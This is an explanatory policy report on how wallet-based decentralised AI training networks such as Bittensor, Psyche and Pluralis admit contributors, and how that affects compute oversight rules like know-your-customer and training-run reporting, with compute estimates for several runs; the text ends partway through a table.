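# Wallet-Based Participation in AI Training Networks and the Oversight of Computing Power

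## What wallet addresses, training networks and compute oversight are

Some AI models are trained over the internet by many separate parties who lend their computers to a single training run. A contributor often joins with only a wallet address, an identifier derived from a cryptographic key, which anyone can create without giving a name. The network's software scores the contributor's work, pays the address in cryptocurrency, and records registrations, scores and payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that participants can add to but not delete from.

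Governments have come to treat computing power ("compute") as a way to oversee AI development. Their rules and plans require sellers of computing power to identify their customers, and developers to report training runs above a certain size. Both requirements assume there is a business that officials can find and contact. When participants join a training run through wallet addresses, the seller or developer may not be such a business.

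### Keys, addresses and signatures

A wallet address starts life as a random number. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, the software generates a private key of 64 hexadecimal characters (256 bits), as the documentation page *Ethereum accounts* explains. An elliptic-curve calculation turns the private key into a public key. The software then puts the public key through a hash function, which reduces any input to a string of fixed length and which nobody can practically run backwards, keeps the last 20 bytes of the result and adds "0x" at the front. The 42 characters that come out are the address. Since nobody can work back from the public key to the private one, the owner can show the address to the whole world. Creating an account costs nothing and needs nobody's approval, so one person can make a thousand of them. (Strictly, the address belongs to an account, and a wallet is the application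 that manages it. Everyday usage runs the two together.)

Bittensor, a blockchain network that hosts AI training among other projects, splits this identity across two keys. According to Bittensor's *Wallets and keys*, a "coldkey" holds the money and signs registrations, while a "hotkey" is stored on the working machine and is tied to the participant's ID number in the network. One wallet can hold many hotkeys. A list of words, 12 by default, can regenerate each key, so anyone who has the coldkey's words controls the funds.

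The owner of an address acts under it by signing messages with the private key. The signing software typically hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message and the key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for digital signatures, approves only algorithms designed so that no one without the private key can forge a signature on a new message. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that the message has not changed since signing and that the signer controlled the private key.

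A working key pair does not establish who its holder is. NIST points out that nothing in the mathematics stops the holder from signing a letter and passing it off as the US President's. Tying a key to a name takes a separate step, such as a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for the owner after seeing proof of identity. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, a companion NIST document, therefore lists possession of the private key and the identity of its owner as separate assurances. A wallet address alone provides at most the first assurance.

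A signature does not establish that one particular person is behind the key. NIST's definition of a signatory includes people, organisations, devices and processes. One person may run fifty hotkeys, a company's staff may share one, and a script may sign with no one present. Keys also get stolen. In July 2024, a compromised release of Bittensor's software package copied coldkey material off the machines that installed it, which let the thief produce signatures indistinguishable from the owners'. A signature also does not show which country the signer is in, which matters for rules that depend on a customer's location.

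Wallet addresses are therefore pseudonymous rather than anonymous, a distinction defined in Pfitzmann and Hansen's (2010) widely used vocabulary for privacy research. An anonymous contributor leaves nothing that connects one piece of work to another, whereas a pseudonymous contributor acts under a lasting identifier with no public tie to a legal identity. Anyone who later links that identifier to a name can link the name to all the work done under it. In a passage of the Bitcoin paper reproduced in the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *The Quotable Satoshi*, Bitcoin's inventor, who went by Satoshi Nakamoto, advised using a new key pair for each transaction because revealing the owner of one key could expose that owner's other transactions.

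Contributors to a training network cannot easily follow that advice, because their registration and reputation are tied to a particular key. Bittensor lets a participant swap an old hotkey for a new one, but the registrations and the stake that others have placed on the old key move to the new one. A contributor who wants no link to the old key has to register a new one separately and rebuild their reputation and stake.

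### One model, many computers

Developers usually train large models on chips in one building because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In data parallelism, each machine holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data, and combines its proposed changes with those of the other machines after every batch. Training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over a home internet connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Low-communication training reduces how often the machines exchange results. Each machine takes many training steps alone, then sends a pseudo-gradient, a summary of how its copy of the model has changed. The network combines the summaries to update the shared model, and every machine starts the next round from there.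 DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, allowed up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts traffic by a factor of about 500. Rounding the numbers to fewer bits, or sending only the largest changes, cuts it further. The loss of performance grows with the number of participants. Going from one machine or cluster to eight reduces performance about as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and Epoch AI's rough extrapolation to 10,000 is a factor of six.

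Big companies want these techniques too, because a single site may not be able to get enough electricity for a training run, so they split the run across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes calling this "distributed" training, where one central entity controls the work at many sites, and includes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among its examples. It reserves "decentralised" for training on computers that a community provides, without a central coordinating entity. People in the field use the two words interchangeably, and Epoch AI applies "decentralized" to both. For a regulator the two cases have little in common, because in distributed training there is still one company to deal with, however many data centres it uses.

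The second half of the definition is a bit too strict for existing networks, however. Kryś and colleagues cite INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, as an example of decentralised training, but a startup that sets up a run looks very much like a coordinator. They also concede that no protocol had become fully decentralised when they wrote. They distinguish two ways a network can remain centralised. Its machines may synchronise through a single server, or an organisation may assign the work and monitor the participants. A looser definition is therefore more useful, in which decentralised training means training a single model on computers that many independent parties contribute over the internet, with or without a coordinator. Whether there is a coordinator, and how much it controls, then has to be checked for each run.

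Training networks also differ in whom they admit. Even a run with many contributors can keep an allowlist of participants whom an operator has approved. Other networks are permissionless, meaning anyone who meets the technical and payment conditions can join. Both kinds can use wallet addresses, and the operator may well have a name on file for an address on an allowlist.

### Why governments watch computing power

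Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the standard case for overseeing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They observe that more training compute has reliably produced more capable models, and argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI for four reasons.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that required permits. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they run. Few firms supply it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a single Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and a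 single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of those chips. Ownership is also increasingly concentrated. According to Epoch AI's data, which do not capture every chip in the world, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Decentralised training weakens some of these reasons much more than others. Chips are still physical objects made in a handful of factories, and Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on them to remain effective. The main problem is detection. Sastry and colleagues said in a footnote that training spread over many data centres or lower-quality hardware might undermine it, and a few hundred machines in a few dozen places are not recognisable by satellite.

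Quantity survives in principle, though it needs some care with units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of them. Chip speed is a rate, operations per second, and people mix up the two all the time. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter of the model and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, which gives

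6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which extra duties apply, at 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 170 times as much. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that speed would total roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. This hints at how much computation volunteers could supply, but it is not a forecast. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation is a very different workload from AI training, so the raw figures do not carry over directly.

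In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs were about a thousand times smaller than the largest runs by leading companies, and thought it unlikely that they would catch up this decade. This is reassuring about frontier models but not about legal thresholds, which stay fixed unless legislators change them. The largest decentralised runs used around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 17 times below the European threshold, and decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year.

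### Sellers who identify, developers who report

Most AI developers rent their chips, so a government that knows who owns a data centre still doesn't know who is using it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would fill this gap by requiring compute providers to verify who their customers are, as banks already do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes checks on a customer's identity, beneficial owners, key personnel and stated purpose. A provider's billing records already show how many chip-hours a customer uses, but the provider can't readily see whether the customer is buying compute for the same training run elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for when a developer deliberately splits one run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies so that no single job attracts notice. Low-communication training methods make this considerably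 easier.

Reporting duties fall instead on the developer, who can know about the whole training run. The European threshold works this way, as did a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The weakness is that regulators must trust the developers' figures. Ansari compared the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

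Both duties are hard to apply to wallet-based networks. In an ordinary cloud sale, a KYC rule makes the seller identify the buyer. In a wallet-based training run, the unknown party supplies the compute and is paid for it, so it is far from clear who the customer is, or whether there is a sale of the kind that legislators had in mind. A contributor who rents machines from a cloud company may have given that company a passport and a credit card, but the company's records don't link the contributor's name to the wallet address. For the reporting duty, it is hard to identify the developer, because each contributor has done only a fraction of the run's total arithmetic, perhaps a tiny one. A company or foundation that directed the run is the natural candidate, but if nobody directed it, the duty may apply to no one.

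This raises the question of whether wallet-based training runs fall outside the rules on identifying customers and reporting large runs. It also raises the question of whether a regulator could still use the networks' public ledgers, which keep a lasting record of what each address did, to find out who trained what.

The evidence on these subjects is of several kinds, which support different conclusions. A protocol document can establish what the software requires of a new participant, but not who took part. Reports on completed runs are better evidence of participation, although the coordinator usually writes them. Legal texts specify who owes a duty but leave open how an agency would apply it to a kind of network their drafters did not anticipate. Court and enforcement cases help with that question only by analogy, because they developed around money rather than model training. Ledger entries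 are hard to alter, but they may omit anything that happened off-chain, such as in ordinary cloud storage. Tracing studies measure how often investigators can link an address to a person, under conditions that may not resemble a training network. Policy proposals are designs, and most have not yet been tested on an uncooperative contributor.

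## How training networks admit contributors

A training run that accepts work from strangers needs some protection against bad work. A network with an allowlist vets people before they join, while a permissionless one lets anyone join and checks the work they submit. Operators of both kinds call their networks decentralised.

### Joining a Bittensor training run

Bittensor is the best-documented case of open entry. It consists of subnets, each with its own task, code and way of scoring work. Subnet 3 hosted the training runs of a team that published first as Templar AI and later as Covenant AI. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) states that anyone with an internet connection could contribute to an early run without approval, coordination or identification. The joining procedure largely supports this claim.

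A newcomer starts by running one command that creates a coldkey for the money and a hotkey for the work. The command takes a label for the wallet, which is only the name of a folder on the newcomer's disk, and a password, which according to Bittensor only unlocks the key file on that machine. The newcomer doesn't enter a personal name, an email address or a country.

Next, the newcomer needs TAO, Bittensor's currency, to pay for registration. The admission rules don't cover where the TAO comes from. An exchange that sells it for dollars may well ask for a passport, but the newcomer can also get it from a friend without showing identification.

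The newcomer then sends a registration transaction, signed with the coldkey, that names the subnet and the hotkey. The chain deducts the fee and assigns the hotkey a UID, a numbered slot on the subnet. There is no application form or registration window. The fee is not refunded, even if the contributor loses the slot the next day.

The size of the fee depends on demand. By default, according to Bittensor's *Mining*, each registration multiplies the price by 1.26, and the price halves every 360 blocks, or 72 minutes. If it starts at P₀, then after n registrations and b blocks the next newcomer pays

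P = P₀ × 1.26ⁿ × 2^(−b/360),

with a default floor of 0.0005 TAO and a ceiling of 100 TAO. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) put TAO at $294 in April, which makes the range roughly 15 cents to $29,400.

One person can register many times, since each slot needs its own hotkey but hotkeys are free. The total fee depends on how quickly they register. Each registration multiplies the price by 1.26, so three almost exactly double it, and it halves again after 72 minutes without registrations. Somebody who buys ten slots at once pays about 35 times the opening price. If they buy one every 24 minutes and nobody else registers in between, the price returns to its opening level each time, and they pay only ten times that price. The fee therefore discourages registering many times at once but does little to stop a patient person with many addresses.

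Paying the fee is also no longer the only way to join. Bittensor's *registration_allowed*, a newer page than the mining guide, describes a route through proof of work, in which the newcomer's computer solves a puzzle that takes a lot of calculation. A subnet's owner can open either route or both but must keep at least one open, and so can't shut newcomers out simply by switching registration off.

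The chain never inspects anyone's hardware. Subnets publish their requirements in their own code repositories, and the requirements for training can be steep. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors to a 72-billion-parameter model were each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. A laptop owner could still register by paying the fee, but a laptop could not have done the work in time to earn anything.

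After registering, a miner still has to make itself reachable. Miners on Bittensor usually do this by writing an IP address and port number to the blockchain, where validators look them up. Contributors on Subnet 3 also needed cloud storage. Each created a storage bucket (an online folder) and posted its read keys to the blockchain so that the others could download the contributor's pseudo-gradients. For Covenant-72B, the bucket had to be hosted by the internet company Cloudflare.

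Here the contributor does have to deal with a business that has customer accounts. Cloudflare presumably has an email address and payment details for whoever opened the bucket, and an IP address can be traced to the cloud company or internet provider that assigned it. But the network itself doesn't check identity, because neither the chain nor the validators require the account holder's name.

### How contributors lose their place

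A subnet has 256 slots by default. Validators can take up to 64 of them, which normally leaves 192 for miners, according to Learn Bittensor's *Mining in Bittensor*. Once a subnet is full, each new registration replaces the participant with the lowest earnings. New participants are normally protected from removal for their first 4,096 blocks, about 13.7 hours, though many subnets set a longer period. A participant who is removed can pay to register again, under the same hotkey or a new one.

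The chain has no function for banning anyone, but Bittensor's *Registration collateral* explains that validators can still remove a contributor by refusing to score it. A contributor without scores earns nothing and is soon first in line for eviction. The effect of one validator's refusal depends on its stake (the tokens behind it), so a contributor loses all its income only if validators holding most of the stake refuse to score it.

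Registration also doesn't guarantee that a contributor's work ends up in the model. In the 2025 run, the network merged the pseudo-gradients of only the 15 top-scoring contributors in each round, and the validator with the most stake published the list. Contributors could ignore the list, but their copies of the model would then have drifted out of step and their scores would have dropped. One validator therefore had considerable power over who trained the model, even though nobody controlled who registered. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove.

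Admitting strangers exposes a network to disruption. According to Learn Bittensor, someone discovered one Christmas Day that they could disrupt the whole Templar subnet by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. The 2025 design rescales every contribution so that no one contributor can overwhelm the rest. Lidin and colleagues concede that a contributor could still do harm if the scoring missed its behaviour, or if it attacked once before its score fell.

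Since an excluded contributor can return under a fresh hotkey, Bittensor has added an optional deposit. Taostats' *Miner registration collateral* describes it as live on the main network but off until a subnet opts in. Of the registration price T, the chain locks a share p on the hotkey and burns the rest. It then releases k units of the deposit for every unit the contributor earns. Suppose a cheat earns E before the validators catch on and stop scoring. The cheat has paid T and received E in rewards plus kE of the deposit, and so breaks even when

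E + kE = T, or E = T / (1 + k).

In Bittensor's worked example, the price is 10 TAO, p = 0.9 and k = 0.2, so a cheat must earn about 8.3 TAO to break even. If the chain burned all 10 TAO as a plain fee, the cheat would have to earn 10. At the same price, then, a deposit deters cheats less than a fee does, although the guide presents it as the stronger deterrent. The deposit's advantage is that honest contributors get most of it back, so an owner could charge a much higher price without driving them off.

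The deposit also ties contributors more closely to their hotkeys. The chain generally blocks miners from swapping a hotkey that still has a deposit on it, so a miner who wants to escape a bad record has to give up the money. These measures work without anyone learning the identity of the person who cheated.

Validators can add their own conditions. In one of Bittensor's examples, a marketplace for computing power, they verify how many machines a miner has and refuse to score it unless it has posted a deposit for each machine. They could presumably also demand proof of identity, because their scoring code can reject a hotkey for any reason. Bittensor's guides contain no example of a subnet that demands such proof.

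### Who can change the rules on Bittensor

A subnet's owner can change the minimum and maximum registration fee, according to Bittensor's list of settings, and can cut the number of slots to 64, according to the mining guide. These powers can make slots expensive and scarce, but they don't let the owner admit only approved people. The owner may also be hard to identify, because a subnet belongs to a coldkey like any other.

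The people who govern the whole network have more power than any subnet owner. They can also change the registration settings, and a network upgrade could in principle change any of the rules above. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* describes three people, a "triumvirate", who manage the shared account that approves these upgrades.

The concentration of this power became a public dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control and of suspending emissions, the newly issued tokens that pay contributors, to Covenant's subnets. Steeves denied that he could suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The two men had co-authored the 2025 paper on permissionless training. The published accounts don't settle who is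 right, but if Dare is, someone could empty a training subnet by cutting off its contributors' pay, without removing any registrations.

Covenant's departure also means that the storage and hardware conditions described above applied only to runs that have now finished. Bittensor itself sets the rules on fees, slots and eviction, and they still apply across its subnets.

### Psyche and INTELLECT-1

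Nous Research, an AI developer, built its Psyche network on Solana, another public blockchain. In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company promised open infrastructure and censorship-resistant training, but said it would screen providers of computing power for the test network and put them on an allowlist. People who wanted to take part had to apply by email. The company said a permissionless network would follow "over time" but set no date.

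Psyche's pseudonymous identities are technically much the same as Bittensor's, but Nous Research decided who could use them to join, so having a wallet wasn't enough. A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, coordinates each Psyche run and keeps the list of participants. A machine that reports to a Solana contract has to sign its transactions with a Solana key, and Psyche's machines also find one another through public keys that they generate themselves.

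The introduction to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which sets out the architecture, describes infrastructure that lets anyone take part in training. But the roadmap a few paragraphs later begins with a "permissioned testnet", a restriction that was easy to miss.

Nous Research doesn't explain why it screens contributors, but one likely reason is that it couldn't yet check strangers' work reliably. Nous calls practical verification an open problem. Two honest machines with the same data produce slightly different results, because rounding errors depend on the chips and the order of the calculations, and Psyche's compression adds more variation. A checker therefore has to accept some difference. If the tolerance is too tight, the checker rejects honest work, and if it is too loose, an attacker can repeatedly push the model slightly off course. Choosing trustworthy contributors makes this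 problem much less urgent.

Psyche has since moved on to training several models in parallel. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that smart contracts coordinate these runs "with no human intermediary". A smart contract can admit everyone or only approved contributors, and the announcement doesn't specify who may join. The whitelist is therefore the latest admission rule that Nous Research clearly stated in these documents.

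The evidence on how Prime Intellect admitted contributors to INTELLECT-1 is second-hand. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) describes the run's hardware as volunteer clusters, whereas Lidin and colleagues classify the run as permissioned, with whitelisted participants. These descriptions can both be true, since a coordinator can select from volunteers. Lidin and colleagues stood to gain from the classification because it made their own run stand out, but they specialize in the same techniques and compared the two models directly. Their classification doesn't establish how Prime Intellect admitted contributors to later INTELLECT runs.

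### IOTA, Pluralis and Gensyn

IOTA, which the company Macrocosmos designed for Bittensor's Subnet 9, lets miners register at any time but assigns their work centrally. A program called the orchestrator gives each miner some layers of the model. The miner then waits for the next full synchronisation, copies the current state from the others and starts work. Because no miner has to hold the whole model, Quinque and colleagues expected IOTA to accept anything from consumer graphics cards to the newest data-centre chips. They wrote shortly before its release, when they had only preliminary results for the design.

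Quinque and colleagues chose a central orchestrator so that it could monitor all interactions between participants. They don't describe a power to refuse particular miners, but the orchestrator hands out every task, so whoever runs it could stop giving tasks to a given hotkey. IOTA is therefore permissionless but not very decentralised. A regulator would find an operator who can see what every contributor is doing but may know each one only by its hotkey.

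Pluralis does not require contributors to have a wallet to join a training run. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, the contributor's software presents an access token from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and exchanges it for a place in the run. Pluralis uses the token only to identify the contributor. Several machines can join under one token, and the leaderboard adds up their points, so contributors with many machines have an incentive to use the same token for all of them.

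The authorisation service turns newcomers away when the run is full, and there is no waiting list. Those who get in download their part of the model and then spend several hours synchronising before they process any data. The guide mentions no other grounds for refusal, but a service that checks every token could presumably reject a particular one. The guide also does not mention checking legal names, so contributors remain pseudonymous in that sense, although Hugging Face, the company that runs the account system, may have their email addresses and login records. Pluralis seems to be open to almost anyone with a suitable machine when a place is free, but it has a better starting point for identifying contributors than Bittensor does.

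Gensyn has no official training run to join. Its RL Swarm software let machines across the internet do reinforcement learning together, a form of training in which a model tries things and learns from rewards. Gensyn has moved the software to an archive of legacy products, with a notice that no official swarms are running. Its current tools have other purposes, such as running finished models so that anyone can reproduce the output exactly. Unofficial swarms may exist, and their organisers could make their own rules.

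### The rules compared

| Network | Credential | Fee or stake | Hardware condition | Identity check, terms or barred countries | Who can exclude a contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor subnets (current rules) | Coldkey and hotkey | Floating fee or proof of work; optional deposit | None on the chain; each subnet publishes its own. Covenant-72B expected eight B200 chips | None in the joining guides | Validators, by not scoring; the chain evicts the lowest earner when slots run out |
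| IOTA (2025 design) | Bittensor keys | Bittensor's registration cost | Wide range, down to consumer cards | None in the design paper | As on Bittensor; the orchestrator's operator probably could too |
| Psyche test network | Place on a whitelist, plus keys | None in the announcement | Must deliver work in reasonable time | Screening by Nous Research, with no published criteria | Nous Research at entry; the smart contract removes unresponsive machines |
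| INTELLECT-1 | Place on a whitelist, according to Lidin and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown beyond the whitelist | Whoever kept the whitelist |
| Pluralis | Hugging Face token | None in the join guide | Guide assumes a stable connection of about 200 megabits per second for a quick download | Account check only; no legal name in the join guide | The authorisation service, when the run is full |
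| Gensyn RL Swarm | No official run to join | – | – | – | – |

Wallet-based identity and open entry do not always occur together. Psyche's test network used blockchain keys and kept an allowlist, while Pluralis appears to admit newcomers without approving them one by one and has no wallet in its joining procedure. Whether a network uses wallets is therefore a poor guide to whether its operator knows who the contributors are. Among these networks, only Bittensor's subnets, including IOTA's, clearly combine wallet-based identity with open entry, and the gap in oversight looks widest there.

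### Written rules and actual contributors

Some of these rules are enforced much more strictly than others. The Bittensor chain collects the registration fee and evicts low earners automatically, so contributors can't negotiate exceptions. Contributors to Covenant-72B were expected to have eight B200 chips, but the registration procedure didn't check for them. The permissionless network that Nous Research promised was still a plan. Documentation also falls behind the software. Bittensor's own mining guide, for example, continued to describe the fee as the only control on admission after that had stopped being true.

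A network may bar contributors from some countries even if its joining guide doesn't list them. Companies often put such restrictions in the terms of service for a website or an app, which a contributor may accept without reading. The restrictions are hard to enforce when the network identifies contributors only by a key. An operator could block IP addresses from a particular country, but a contributor can rent a server somewhere else.

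Open rules also reveal little about who has joined. A subnet's 192 miner slots could belong to 192 unrelated people or to a few people with many hotkeys each. Lidin and colleagues tried to make multiple registrations unprofitable. Their formula subtracts the lowest score from each contributor's score and squares the result before dividing up the rewards, so someone with ten chips should earn more from one strong entry than from ten weak ones. This gives people a reason to register only once, but it can't show how many of them did.

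An allowlist shows that someone chose to admit each contributor, but not what they knew about the contributor at the time. Nous Research may have signed contracts with data-centre companies under their legal names, or it may have approved contributors based on an email and a description of their hardware. Its announcement is consistent with either, and a regulator who asked for the list could receive company names or just email addresses and public keys.

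## Who took part in the runs so far, and how much compute they used

Published accounts of the training runs give some idea of who actually joined, but they count keys, machines and chips rather than people.

### The Gauntlet run of 2025

The early run on Bittensor's Subnet 3 trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In each round of its scoring system, Gauntlet, a validator took the pseudo-gradients of five contributors, applied each one to the model and measured how much the model's error fell on a sample of text. Single measurements were noisy, so the validator combined them into a running rating for each contributor, similar to a chess rating.

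The run lasted 20,000 rounds. The standard script had each contributor process about 400,000 tokens per round, and the network merged 15 contributions, which comes to

15 × 400,000 × 20,000 = 1.2 × 10¹¹,

or 120 billion tokens. But contributors could change the script, and a round was long enough for a single H100 chip to process more than the standard amount. Better work earned more, so some of them probably did. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate the total, at 100 to 200 billion tokens. Even the people who set up the run didn't know how much training had gone into their own model.

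The model performed about as well as one of similar size trained conventionally on 120 billion tokens. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely ending for a passage, and their scores on two other tests were within half a point of each other. The paper doesn't give the number of keys that registered or the length of the run in days. It is good evidence that open entry can produce a working model, but it doesn't help in estimating how many people took part.

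### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B had sixty times as many parameters. The TAO Daily, a trade publication that covers Bittensor, reported the model's launch on 16 September 2025. In February 2026, it reported in *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* that the model had finished pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns from raw text.

Contributors trained for a fixed 20 minutes per round and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were busy almost 95% of the time. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, needed over eight minutes for each exchange. The improvement came largely from compression, which shrank the data each contributor sent by a factor of more than 146.

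The network merged at most 20 contributions per round and averaged 16.9. An average of 24.4 contributors submitted work each round, so seven or eight were left out, either because their work failed a check or because others scored higher. Lidin and colleagues kept this surplus deliberately so that replacements were ready when contributors dropped out. They counted at least 70 IDs over the whole run. Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449*, describes about 20 distinct peers, which is a fair description of a single round but not of the whole run. Participation also fell short of the team's plans, and the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its token target.

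The paper's settings allow a rough check on the run's duration. Each contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. If the total of 1.1 trillion tokens covers only merged work, the run needed about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days without a break. Press reports suggest about five months, and pauses or restarts may account for the difference.

Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models of similar size that had been through ordinary data-centre training, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B:

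| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| HellaSwag (passage endings) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
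| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |

This is a respectable result on fewer tokens, but the three models were trained on different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. Clark thought a model like Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

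The team then made a chat version by fine-tuning the model outside the network. It followed instructions much better than K2's chat version (64.7% against 45.5% on the IFEval test) but did worse on school mathematics problems (63.9% against 79.0% on GSM8K).

### Working out the compute

The rule of six operations per parameter per token has a simple basis. To process a token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes six operations in all. For Covenant-72B the rule gives

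6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) = 4.75 × 10²³ FLOP.

By the same rule, K2 took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP and LLaMA-2-70B took 8.4 × 10²³.

The rule counts only the computation that went into the model, and the chips may have done considerably more. If the token total leaves out rejected submissions, and the rejected contributors each did as much computation as the others, the contributors performed about 24.4/16.9 = 1.44 times as much arithmetic in total, or 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Some networks also repeat calculations to save memory. On Pluralis' Agora system, machines redo the forward pass through the model before adjusting the parameters, which raises the arithmetic from six operations per parameter per token to about eight.

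### Other runs up to December 2026

INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP and used up to 14 nodes with a total of 112 H100s. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 nodes, but these generated attempts at problems, which the company used to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself, so the rule of six doesn't apply. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for INTELLECT-3.

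Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on its Psyche test network. Training on 1.2 trillion tokens took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Nous Research called it the largest distributed pre-training run ever, though Covenant-72B has since overtaken it. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing because each question has four possible answers. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% with about a fifth of the compute, so a large FLOP total doesn't guarantee a capable model. Nous Research has since used Psyche for post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model post-trained on nodes in data centres, 24 of them by Nous Research's count.

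Pluralis comes closest to the popular picture of volunteers with gaming computers, since each contributor needs only enough memory for part of the model. Its first public run, Node0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model for just over three weeks in 2025. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, reports more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips but only 303 active participants. Of these, 78 contributed over an exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations) each. An Nvidia RTX 3090 gaming card can do that in about eight hours at full speed, so roughly three-quarters of the participants contributed no more than one such card could in that time.

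The next run, Pluralis-8B, lasted 40 days in 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer chips, which joined 669 times and left 607 times. It describes Pluralis' own nodes as a small set. They may have been few, but a dashboard that Pluralis published during the run showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power at one point. Contributors supplied the other 8%, about as much as two or three H100s. The shares may have differed at other times, but the paper alone gives a very different impression of who trained the model. Only Pluralis' nodes averaged the updates, and the paper acknowledges that the run depended on them and was not decentralised.

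Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists one more run, a systems test in September 2026 with 13 billion parameters and 62.4 billion tokens.

Orion-100B is the largest model of 2026 in this group by parameter count. Macrocosmos, the company behind IOTA, trained it for about two days on 1.1 billion tokens, then stopped because of the cost. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes it as a demonstration that the system works at this size. The run used about 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B and was closed to outsiders. Macrocosmos had tried open entry with a 15-billion-parameter model in June 2025, but overload and attacks brought the system down almost immediately.

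Subnet 3 has moved to a method that makes compute very hard to estimate. In a contest from June to August 2026, miners took the current best model, called the champion, tried to improve it however they liked, and entered the result against it. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page for the finished model, records 2,163 duels and 203 changes of champion. The model has 8.6 billion parameters despite its name and averages 62.3% on eleven tests, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B. The page doesn't identify the training data or establish whether it contained test questions. Miners chose their own hardware, data and training time, so there is no token count to put into the formula, and a total would also have to include the compute used by losing challengers.

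| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Participation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes | Up to 112 H100s |
| Gauntlet run | 2025 | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion | 0.7–1.4 × 10²¹ | 15 contributions merged per round | Contributors' choice; one H100 was enough |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | – |
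| Node0 | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 303 participants | Over 1,700 consumer-grade chips |
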